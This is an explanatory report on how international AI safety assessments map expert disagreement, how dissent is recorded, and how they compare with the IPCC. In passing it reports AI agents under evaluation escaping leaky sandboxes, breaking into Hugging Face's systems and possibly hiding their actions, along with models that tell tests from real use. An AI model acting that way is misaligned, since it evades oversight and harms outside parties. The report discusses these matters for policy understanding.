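# Scientific assessments that map agreement and disagreement among AI experts

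## What are these assessments, and what do AI scientists disagree about?

Scientific assessments of artificial intelligence (AI) are documents in which appointed experts review existing evidence for policymakers, without doing new research. Governments requested the first international assessment at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and it became the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report). The Safety Report covers only general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Examples include the models behind chatbots and those behind AI agents, which carry out multi-step work with little supervision. A scientific panel appointed by the United Nations General Assembly began publishing in July 2026. The Singapore Consensus is a related document that lists research priorities, which scientists from companies, universities and governments first drew up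 in 2025.

These assessments are awkward to write because the scientists best qualified to write them disagree publicly about how dangerous AI is, and some of the most eminent hold incompatible views.

### The public split

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology behind today's AI. Forlini (2026) observed in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about AI's risks.

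Hinton said in Toronto in November 2026 that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is closer than he had ever believed and that we do not know how to keep it under control (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, said in a July 2026 statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or in malicious hands (Xinhua, 2026, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*). Paul Christiano, who helped invent the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, put the risk of an AI takeover next year at about 10% and called the risk within three years high (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

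People who reject the gravest warnings about AI disagree about how much there is to worry about. LeCun told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In Seoul in October 2026, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, according to the Korean reporter 박 (2026) in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, also rejects the talk of extinction by 2030, but he thinks AI poses many real risks and is already doing harm.

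### Four separate disputes

These statements answer different questions, and describing scientists as "split" treats those questions as one. A scientist can expect very fast progress and still think people will stay in charge of AI. Another can doubt that progress will be that fast or that AI will take over, and still think AI is causing serious damage today.

One dispute is about how fast capabilities will grow. LeCun has argued for years that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "can get only so powerful", in the words of Cade Metz of the New York Times. The blog post *Turing award winner, Yann Lecun, doesn't believe that LLMs are the way* (2026) excerpts Metz's January 2026 article. By October LeCun was making an exception for mathematics and software development. He said in Seoul that in other fields current AI mostly replays knowledge people have already accumulated,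 and that no superhuman system will appear all at once because progress comes gradually, field by field.

The exception is large because AI is itself made of mathematics and software. In the second full edition of the Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that progress could accelerate dramatically before 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They thought it equally plausible that progress would continue at its current rate, or that shortages of data or energy would slow it. In the interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) had recorded the same range of possibilities as a disagreement among experts. Some thought a slowdown "by far most likely", and others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely.

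Another question is whether loss of control is plausible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation where people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or stop it. Bengio gives three conditions for it: a misaligned goal (one that differs from what people intended), the capability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Hinton takes the danger seriously for a more general reason. He argued in Toronto that being intelligent is very different from wanting what we want, and that there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

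In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Experts disagree about what the incident shows. LeCun blames the "leaky" test environments (sandboxes) and calls such incidents "totally preventable". In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) blame a failure of corporate oversight, which they say the panel has presented as a technical mystery. The UN panel accepts that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it is more worried that agents trained by today's methods can take up goals of their own, break safety rules that they know about and hide what they have done.

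So all of them agree that the containment was bad. They disagree about the agents, which LeCun said were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That disagreement is at least partly factual, and records of the agents' instructions and actions could narrow it. Those records would be much less help in settling whether one breach that people stopped points to systems that nobody could stop. The panel did not draw that conclusion or predict severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as reassuring.

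The likelihood of extinction is an even narrower question, and not all the percentages people cite refer to it. Christiano's 10% is for an AI takeover. In his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process, but a takeover that left humanity alive would still count.

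Hinton has said that AI could cause human extinction even with no malicious person involved, because it may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近*, reported on his September 2026 interview with the BBC. Shortly before the interview, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, had put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. Hinton said that 10% was not unreasonable and that it would be foolish to say 1%, but that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate. He was surer about the timing. He used to think the danger was 30 to 50 years off, then 10 to 20, and now thinks it is perhaps ten or less.

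This is a strange kind of number, since it comes with an admission that no method produced it. Surveys have collected many similar numbers from AI researchers, and people also disagree about how to report them. LeCun thinks talk of extinction is itself harmful. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he called fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and linked them to depression among high school students.

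The remaining dispute is over how much present harms should weigh against future ones. Marcus argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made the harms that AI already causes worse. Tucker and colleagues object that the UN panel could have chosen any AI incident for its first thematic brief, but chose loss of control while "sidelining tried-and-tested corporate liability". Neither complaint depends on how likely extinction is. A reader could accept Hinton's 10% and still want governments to begin with liability law, or think extinction very unlikely and still want some scientists working on it. More evidence would do little to settle this dispute because it is about what deserves attention.

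Assessment writers cannot stay out of that dispute, because they have to decide what to cover. The interim Safety Report of 2024 had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left those four subjects to other assessments, including the UN panel's. The panel's preliminary report is broader, covering human rights, democracy, child safety and the economy as well as security.

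The disputes also have a common cause that has little to do with computer science. Bengio wrote in 2024 that views of the large risks often differ because people have different expectations about what steps society will take to limit them and how well those steps will work. LeCun's optimism is a forecast about safety standards at least as much as about machines. He said in Seoul that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

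### Four kinds of document

A politician who says that "AI experts agree" may be relying on any of several kinds of document, and a scientist's name means something different on each kind.

An assessment of evidence sets out what the published research supports and where researchers differ. The people named in the Safety Report took part in writing, advising or reviewing, but they do not necessarily agree with its contents. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported the work. The report also makes no specific policy recommendations.

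An agreed research agenda requires less agreement, because its participants only have to agree on what to study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing the risk of loss of control. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny can endorse that section as readily as someone who thinks it is large, since both want better measurements. This kind of agreement is useful, but it doesn't show that the participants agree about how large the risk is.

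People who sign an open letter endorse a demand. *AI experts urge UN to draw red lines around the tech*, for instance, describes a call for the United Nations to set up enforced global controls on AI by the end of 2026, signed by Hinton, Bengio and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. The organisers of a letter can count their supporters, but they rarely publish how many people read the text and declined to sign.

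In an expert survey, researchers put the same questions to many specialists and publish the spread of answers. This records dissent that a letter leaves out. But the answers are opinions that respondents seldom have to justify, and the results depend heavily on who replies. One kind of assessment can also draw on another. The 2026 Safety Report used scenarios and forecasts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict.

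### From Bletchley Park to the United Nations

Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. In a joint declaration, the governments attending stated that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness and privacy. They commissioned a "State of the Science" report, chaired by Bengio.

The model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies founded in 1988. Its scientists periodically review published climate research for governments. In the week before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said the IPCC had inspired him because its purpose was to reach an international scientific consensus.

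Bengio's team had six months to produce the interim edition before the next summit, in Seoul. Thirty countries, the European Union (EU) and the United Nations each named a member of its Expert Advisory Panel, which advises the chair, and the British government agreed that the scientists would have full discretion over the content. The first full edition came out shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025, and the second shortly before a summit in India in 2026. By then the OECD had also named a panel member. The United States, which had sent a Commerce Department official to the 2024 panel, was no longer among the countries that named members, of which there were now 29.

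Singapore's initiative began separately, with a one-day scientific meeting on 26 April 2025. The participants' conclusions appeared on 8 May. Singapore AISI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls them a living document, open to further views from researchers. *Strengthening global AI Safety* reports that over 100 experts from 11 countries attended. The abstract of the 2026 edition, included in the listing *Kavli Affiliate* (2026), reports over 100 contributors from 13 countries.

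The UN panel has the most formal mandate of the three. The General Assembly created it by resolution on 26 August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. They are to write annual reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and shorter thematic briefs on emerging issues. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027 (UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

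| Date | Document | Who commissioned or convened it | Experts taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Safety Report, interim edition | Governments at the Bletchley Park summit | 75 |
| January 2025 | Safety Report, first full edition | Same mandate | 96 |
| May 2025 | Singapore Consensus | Singapore, as host of the conference | Over 100 |
| February 2026 | Safety Report, second full edition | Same mandate as in 2024 | Over 100 |
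| July 2026 | UN panel, preliminary report | UN General Assembly | 40 |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus, second edition | Second meeting in the Singapore series | Over 100 |
| September 2026 | UN panel, first thematic brief | UN General Assembly | 40 |

The head counts are not comparable, because the Safety Report's total includes advisers and government nominees as well as a writing team of a little over 30 people, while the UN's figure of 40 counts only panel members.

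The groups overlap. Bengio leads one series and helps to lead another. Amandeep Gill, who sat on the Safety Report's advisory panel in 2024 as the UN's nominee, now coordinates the UN panel's secretariat. Two participants in the public quarrel were senior advisers to the Safety Report, Christiano for the 2024 edition and Hinton for the 2026 edition. LeCun is not among the senior advisers to either.

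## Who decides what the International AI Safety Report says, and how can an expert dissent?

The Safety Report's listed contributors have very unequal power over its text. The chair has the final say on everything in it. Members of the Expert Advisory Panel can comment on drafts, and a member whose objection is rejected can record it in a differing-views note, which is a footnote or an appendix entry. The interim edition of May 2024 has two of these notes in an appendix, both from the same person.

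### The chair's powers

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules in 33 short paragraphs of principles and procedures, dated 1 February 2024, three months after the Bletchley Park summit. Paragraph 8 requires reports to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". Explaining why matters because a policymaker who learns only that opinions differ can't tell which side has the better evidence. Since the paragraph covers the whole field, LeCun's arguments belong in the Safety Report even though he has no role in it, but the report's writers decide how to word them.

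Other principles require a range of views among the contributors, openness about their interests and neutrality on policy. Because the field moves fast, writers may cite high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed.

Paragraphs 16 and 17 give the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the report and final authority over its scope, the membership of the writing group and the content, including the wording. As host of the summit, Britain commissioned Bengio as chair, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the web page that accompanied the first full edition.

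| Role | Who chooses them | What they do | Right to a differing-views note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | British government | Decides scope, writers and final wording | Not needed |
| Writing group | Chair, advised by the secretariat | Drafts the text | No |
| Senior advisers | Chair | Guide and support the writers | No |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Governments and international bodies | Advises the chair and comments on drafts | Yes |
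| Secretariat | Britain's AI Safety Institute and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec | Recruits writers, collects the panel's comments, coordinates edits | No |

The right to a note depends on nomination by a government, not on scientific standing. In 2024, the civil servants whom several governments had sent to the panel had this right, but Christiano, as a senior adviser, did not.

As a group, the scientists have full discretion over the content in relation to outsiders, but within the group the chair decides, without a vote. The disclaimer still covers the chair, Yoshua Bengio, whose own views are well known. In September 2026, he warned of an "unprecedented threat" in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*.

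The UK government also states that no government or company influenced the content of the 2025 edition. Governments did have some input, since officials on the panel could comment on drafts and British civil servants coordinated the edits. The statement probably means that no government could insist on a change.

There are two accounts of who made the rules. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) said that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally and given the chair full editorial control. Five months later, the UK government described the procedures as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Both may be true, if the panel accepted rules that Britain had drafted. Either way, the rules were public on the day Britain announced the panel's members, so the members had little opportunity to bargain over them as a group.

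### The route an objection takes

The panel must meet at least twice for each report, and the chair runs the meetings. For the interim edition, members helped shape the scope and later gave feedback on the full draft, according to Bengio's foreword. A member who thinks the draft is too gloomy, as Ireland's member did in 2024, can raise the objection. The secretariat collects it with the other comments and coordinates any edits.

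Under paragraph 31, the chair and the secretariat then try to bring the panel to a consensus. If the writers soften the passage enough to satisfy the member, the matter ends and readers never learn of the objection. If the panel still can't agree, the chair makes "a final decision on substance" under paragraph 32. The rules provide for no vote or appeal, however many members object, and don't require the chair to give reasons.

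Finally, the panel receives a near-final version. Under paragraph 33, members who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't require the chair to reply to a note.

An objector has no formal leverage, but the threat of a note probably gives them some in practice, since a chair who is trying to show international agreement would rather change a paragraph than print a complaint from a government's nominee. If so, the published notes are a poor guide to how much the panel argued, because they leave out any objection that the chair accepted or the member dropped.

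### Two notes from Ireland

Ciarán Seoighe, then at Science Foundation Ireland, a state research funder, wrote both entries in the May 2024 appendix. In the first, he called the report's general tone "excessively negative". He granted that the report describes the future of AI as open, but worried that its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might then take less notice of the report.

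In the second entry, Seoighe asked that future editions assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and that they consider regulation alongside technical fixes. He also wanted the report to cover human rights assessments carried out before anyone develops or deploys an AI system, and called their absence a significant omission.

Neither note disputes a scientific finding or argues that the section on loss of control was too alarming or too calm, although the contributors wrote in the same edition that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". Under paragraph 8, the writers described such disagreements in the main text in their own words, usually without naming anyone. So the appendix shows what one government's nominee thought of the report as a document, but contains almost nothing about the dispute between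 people like Hinton and LeCun.

The entries are also easy to miss. They come after the conclusion, just before the glossary, and are written tersely, like minutes ("Noted concern that..."). In a note immediately before them on plans for the next edition, Bengio promises more on the global AI divide and the environment but does not mention human rights. Pouget and colleagues did notice the entries, and three months later quoted the complaint about tone to support their own criticism that the report covered only risks, when many countries care at least as much about the benefits.

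Seoighe told Silicon Republic in *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), an interview published the day after the first full edition, that Ireland had objected to earlier drafts over fundamental rights and that the team in Britain had dealt with the objection in later versions. He described himself as a conduit for Irish specialists, including Susan Leavy of University College Dublin, who he said had joined the core writing group. (The 2025 edition lists Leavy as a senior adviser.) If his account is right, the most useful result of Ireland's dissent may have been bringing an AI ethicist into work on the next edition.

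The complaint about tone also seems to have faded. By January 2025, Seoighe was telling the interviewer that the report was meant to examine what can go wrong. The introduction to that edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), says that in most applications, most of the time, AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. The interim edition's introduction had no such reassurance. It is unknown whether the writers added it because of Ireland.

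None of this bound the next edition. After what Bengio called extensive consultation, he and his colleagues narrowed the 2026 report to emerging risks and said that other assessments would consider broader concerns, including human rights. But scope is one of the three things on which the chair has the final say, so the chair can withdraw a concession on it at any time.

### No appendix in 2025 or 2026

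Neither of the two full editions lists an appendix of differing views in its table of contents. Experts may still have dissented in footnotes, which the rules also allow and a table of contents would not show.

It is also unclear whether panel members still had the right to a note in 2026. Paragraph 15 applies the rules on organisation and disputes only to the first two publications, the interim edition and the January 2025 edition. Paragraph 14 calls for the rules to be reviewed and updated before any further report. The rules are attached to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), a web notice whose log shows no new version of the rules up to 4 July 2025, only an updated list of panel members. The notice still said on that date that the report could note dissenting views, when planning for the 2026 edition had been under way since February.

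The 2026 edition's account of its review process, however, includes no step for recording feedback that the writers reject (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups read a combined draft. The writers "consider feedback provided by reviewers and incorporate it where appropriate". According to the contributor list, the panel "provided technical feedback only" and does not endorse any policy or regulatory approach.

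That is a much smaller role than the one governments heard about at the start. In the UK government press release that launched the panel, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, Bengio said that the Bletchley countries would "all have a hand in its writing". According to the web page for Bengio's interim edition, the panel had overseen the work. Read literally, "technical feedback only" would have ruled out both of Seoighe's notes, since one was about tone and the other about coverage. But the phrase may be there only to protect members from the suggestion that their governments had signed up to something, and it is not an announcement that the right to a note has ended.

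If there were no further notes, the best-supported explanation is that the writers dealt with objections before publication. Seoighe, the one person known to have used the appendix, has said that this happened with his. Members also have less reason to add a note when the main text already presents their view as one side of a debate. Disclaimers reduce the need further, because members who have not endorsed the text don't have to dissent from it.

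Members may instead have kept quiet because a note carries a name and a country. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes university professors, but also the head of Israel's national AI infrastructure plan, a lawyer from the US Commerce Department and a Sony executive. A signed objection from an official could look like a diplomatic act. There is no direct evidence that this stopped anyone, but IPCC delegates are known to behave this way.

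### How governments approve an IPCC summary

According to the February 2024 press release, the IPCC's practice helped inspire the new rules. But the two bodies differ greatly in who controls the text.

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), governments decide whether to have a report and agree on its outline. Scientists then write the chapters. Experts review the first draft, and both experts and governments review the second. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who did not write or review it and who help keep it balanced. Authors must "clearly identify disparate views" that have significant scientific support, along with the arguments for them. Skea (2025), the IPCC's chair, put this duty more strongly in a presentation, saying that lead authors have to record scientifically valid views even when they can't reconcile them with the consensus.

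Governments control the last stage of an IPCC report, when they approve the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists in the room. According to an IPCC (2024) factsheet, this process makes the statements as clear and direct as possible, and the authors are there to keep any changes consistent with the underlying science. The wording matters because the summaries are the IPCC's most widely circulated products, according to *The Politics of Approval*, and their sentences end up in ministers' speeches and in negotiations.

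In *Governmental Approval*, De Pryck describes the process from sessions she observed between 2014 and 2022. Approving a summary usually takes a week. Delegates go through the draft with tracked changes while the authors sit on a podium and respond to their requests. A sentence passes when nobody else asks to speak. If delegates can't agree on a sentence, the chair can send the parties to an informal huddle at the back of the room or to a contact group led by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

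When no compromise is possible, the IPCC's governing principles require that "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific differences go in the document itself, and differences over policy or procedure go in the report of the session. De Pryck found that delegates dislike seeing their country named in a summary and usually ask for their reservations to go in the minutes instead. Delegates can also agree to delete the disputed sentence, which infuriates the authors. In 2014 governments nearly cut a paragraph on climate justice. The philosopher John Broome, one of the authors, recalled that delegates became "suddenly more cooperative" once the authors threatened to resign.

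The full chapters go through a lighter procedure. Governments accept them as a whole, and the cover must state that they have not approved the text in detail. After that, authors may only make minor edits and changes needed to keep a chapter consistent with the summary. Wording negotiated by diplomats can therefore end up in the scientific text, although the authors must list such changes in writing.

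In the IPCC, a government can hold up a sentence until it accepts the wording, and if bargaining fails, its reservation can be recorded. Members of the Safety Report's panel can't hold up any of the text. The closest IPCC equivalent is the rule for technical papers, which governments review but do not approve. If a paper doesn't otherwise properly reflect differing views from the final government review, a footnote can record them. The Safety Report uses much the same method for its whole text.

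The IPCC is also more open about objections that its authors reject. Once a report is finished, it publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so an outsider can look up who objected to a passage and why the authors refused to change it. Under the 2024 rules for the Safety Report, the process is supposed to be open, but nobody has to publish comments. This seems the more serious weakness for a document meant to map disagreement. Publishing the comments would take little time and give governments no power over the text.

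### Speed, independence and ownership

The Safety Report's design makes it faster to produce than an IPCC assessment. The IPCC's minimum review periods are six weeks for experts, eight for experts and governments together, and another eight for governments on the summary. These add up to 22 weeks, unless governments agree to shorten them. Bengio's team had about 26 weeks to produce the whole interim edition. A full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, according to Pouget and colleagues, which is long enough for most findings about AI models to become outdated.

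Having one person in charge also allows late changes without the new negotiation that line-by-line approval would require. Writing of the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, OpenAI released test results for a new model, o3, that were much stronger than those of earlier models. Bengio added a note from the chair with a chart of the scores, and told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were written. He also said he was among the experts who, until recently, had thought one of the results was out of reach.

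The design also protects the scientists from governments. The IPCC's authors have less protection, as De Pryck's account of its 2014 report on cutting emissions shows. The report included a graph of emissions by countries' income group and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, had worked. Both had implications for the talks that led to the Paris Agreement, and several governments did not want them in the summary. Some authors complained that the summary had become one by policymakers instead of for them. Pouget and colleagues say critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. But De Pryck judged that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some give the authors a useful reality check.

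Because the Safety Report is independent of governments, it depends more on its chair. An IPCC author who slants a chapter has to get it past co-authors, review editors and, if the point reaches the summary, nearly 200 governments. The Safety Report also has many reviewers, but the chair can overrule any of them, and only the panel has had a formal right to record its disagreement in the report.

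The Safety Report gives up government ownership, since no government has approved any of its text. People generally expect a government that has approved an IPCC summary not to dispute its statements in later climate negotiations. Panel members are supposed to promote the Safety Report's findings at home, but their governments can ignore the report, or can stop naming a member, as the United States had done by 2026.

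However, approval binds governments less than its defenders suggest. In 2018, governments spent a week agreeing on every line of the IPCC's summary on 1.5°C of warming. The United States let the summary through but had the minutes record that this did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the next climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

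Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single process could be quick, scientifically independent and politically authoritative at once, so they recommended two. The United Nations would produce a broad report every few years, which governments would help write, as they do for the IPCC. Independent scientists would continue to publish a narrower report on advanced AI every year. Pouget and colleagues warned against linking the two processes too closely, because the slow one could delay the fast one or compromise its independence.

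## How does the report word a disagreement it cannot settle?

The Safety Report uses one of a few wordings when it can't resolve a disagreement. A policymaker learns from some of them only that scientists disagree, and from others why they disagree or what research might settle the question.

| Wording | Example | Edition and page |
|---|---|---|
| "Some experts" against "other experts" | "other experts think that extremely rapid progress is possible or likely" | 2024, p. 9 |
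| A plain statement that no consensus exists | "There is little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely" | 2026, p. 32 |
| Tracing the dispute to its causes | "Disagreements stem in part from differing assumptions" | 2026, p. 84 |
| Listing evidence gaps | "There is limited data on AI adoption and its links to employment outcomes" | 2026, p. 88 |
| Offering several scenarios | "four scenarios developed by the OECD" | 2026, p. 16 |
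| Agreeing on a measure but not on its value | "high-level consensus has emerged" | 2025, p. 149 |

### The pace of AI progress

In 2024, Bengio reported that some experts expected a slowdown while others thought very rapid progress possible or likely. This wording showed how widely opinion ranged, but not how many experts held each view or what they based it on.

Two years later, Bengio and colleagues broke the dispute into parts. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing about fivefold a year, and they judged that this growth could continue until about 2030 without running into hard limits on energy or chips. Experts disagreed about what would happen after that, whether AI's gains in mathematics and programming would carry over to fields such as law, and how much AI could speed up AI research. Each of these questions is easier to investigate than "progress" as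 a whole.

The same edition has four scenarios for 2030, each with a historical parallel. In the first, progress stalls soon after 2025, much as passenger aircraft stopped getting faster after 1960. In the second, it slows, as the discovery of antibiotics did once scientists had found the easy ones. In the third, it stays rapid, like the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years. In the fourth, it accelerates, as DNA sequencing did between 2000 and 2020, until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work.

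Bengio wrote in the foreword that the scenarios and some new forecasts were meant to help policymakers understand "the range of potential outcomes". The scenarios do that well, because a government can check whether a planned law would still make sense in all four. But Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible without giving any of them a probability, and scenarios listed together tend to look equally likely. An official dividing a budget among them needs to know whether the fourth has a one-in-three or a one-in-fifty chance.

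### The effect on jobs

Economists' views on jobs look just as far apart. Some expect AI to have little effect on overall employment. Others argue that if AI surpasses people at nearly all tasks, wages and employment will fall significantly. The second argument is conditional, so an economist who doubts that AI will get that far can still accept it.

Bengio and colleagues trace much of the dispute to two assumptions: whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. They say the outcome also depends on how quickly AI improves and how quickly firms adopt it. Much of the apparent disagreement among economists is therefore the same dispute about the pace of AI progress. This is the report's most useful way of wording a disagreement, because readers learn from it what to watch.

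It also shows why the early data have not settled much. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment. Others found that employment had fallen among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but had held steady or grown among older workers in the same occupations. Both camps can accept all these results because neither made its prediction about the AI systems of 2025.

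The evidence gaps listed in the same section are more promising. Most studies measure "exposure", or whether AI could do or help with some of a job's tasks, because data on how much each occupation uses AI are scarce. Researchers have also paid less attention to the jobs AI creates than to those it replaces. Better data on new jobs would bear directly on one of the two assumptions. Employment statistics can't test the other because it concerns systems that don't exist yet.

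### Marginal risk: one yardstick, different readings

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone can download, study and adapt these open-weight models, which helps researchers and small companies. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. Bengio pointed out in 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, then among the most advanced models, fits on a USB stick.

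By then, according to the same edition, experts had reached a high-level consensus that these releases should be judged by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models and other existing technologies already pose. For example, a model that gives someone a recipe for poison adds little risk if they can find the same recipe in a library.

Estimates of marginal risk differed greatly between harms. In early studies of biological weapons, people with internet access but no AI found relevant information about as often as people who had AI, so the chatbots of 2023 seemed to add little risk. But several studies found that the open release of image generators such as Stable Diffusion had led to a significant increase in sexual images of real people made without their consent and in child sexual abuse material. Many other harms had no estimate, because most research on open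 models did not measure marginal risk.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) nonetheless presented marginal risk as a success. Rishi Bommasani, who has been in the writing group for all three editions of the report, argued that people can agree on a procedure for reducing their uncertainty about a risk "even if experts disagree on the current level" of it.

But what the agreement means depends on what a release is compared with, and each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Bengio warned in 2025 that this could create a "boiling frog" problem, in which each step looks harmless but the total does not. Ten releases in a row that each raised a risk by 5% would raise it by about 63% altogether. To prevent this, companies or regulators must first decide how much total risk they will tolerate. Measuring the risk doesn't settle how much is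 tolerable, and Bengio expected different governments to reach different conclusions.

In 2026, Bengio and colleagues called marginal risk "one approach" and "complex in practice". They neither repeated the claim of a consensus nor said that the consensus had ended. The change may only reflect a shorter discussion, but it makes the agreement look less solid than it did a year earlier.

### The evidence dilemma

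Governments often have to decide what to do about a risk before anyone has measured it well, a problem Bengio called the evidence dilemma. Measures adopted early on thin evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared or make it too late to do anything. His example of a fast-moving risk was cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of AI making it easy. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues added that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

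The dilemma shifts the question from whether a harm will happen, which scientists ask, to what officials should do while the scientists disagree. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would certainly prevent a harm costing £10 million. On average, it pays for itself if the harm is more than 10% likely. If two experts put the chance at 15% and 60%, they disagree widely, but both estimates favour the precaution. If they put it at 8% and 20%, they disagree less, but only the higher estimate favours it.

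So a government can act sensibly without knowing which expert is right, as long as it has some idea of how much harm each mistake would do. The Safety Report leaves policymakers to weigh those harms and, as Bengio wrote in 2025, to choose how much caution to apply when a risk remains ambiguous. That is one reason people on opposite sides of the public split can accept the same text: readers who share LeCun's views can stress the harm from needless rules, while those who share Hinton's can stress the harm from acting too late.

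Real decisions are harder than the arithmetic because a government can usually wait for better information. Waiting makes sense if the evidence will arrive in time and the damage is reversible. If an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, the damage may be irreversible, since nobody can withdraw the model after its release.

Bengio described two ways to ease the dilemma. Companies and governments can agree in advance that new evidence of a risk will trigger particular safeguards, or they can require developers to show that a model is safe before releasing it, so that missing evidence delays the release rather than the safeguard. Both depend on tests that work, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

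### The IPCC's calibrated language

IPCC authors also have to describe things they are unsure of, and they do it with a fixed vocabulary. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tied each of these terms to a range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
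| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely".

A separate scale expresses confidence in a finding. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Together, the two grades give a confidence level from very low to very high. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* for the same assessment bases the evidence grade on type, amount, quality and consistency, and counts theory, data, models and expert judgement as evidence.

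Likelihood and confidence are easy to confuse. A meteorologist and a fortune-teller can both put the chance of rain at 70%, but only the meteorologist's figure deserves much confidence. So the report normally gives a likelihood only when confidence is high. When scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, the report gives no confidence level, only the grades for evidence and agreement.

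The Safety Report uses "likely" in its everyday sense. Bengio and colleagues wrote, for instance, that AI adoption rates across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America "likely remain below 10%". A reader can't tell whether they were 60% sure of this or 95% sure.

### One sentence rewritten

On page 36 of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that experts disagree about whether automating AI research "could dramatically accelerate AI progress in the coming decade". In the IPCC's style, the sentence might read:

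> Within the next few years, AI is unlikely to advance as far in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024 (limited evidence, low agreement).

To write this, an author first needs an event that people could later check, and "dramatically accelerate" isn't one. The rewritten sentence takes its event from a pilot study cited in the same passage, in which researchers asked forecasters whether six years of progress would happen in two. It also shortens the period from a decade to a few years, to match the researchers' question.

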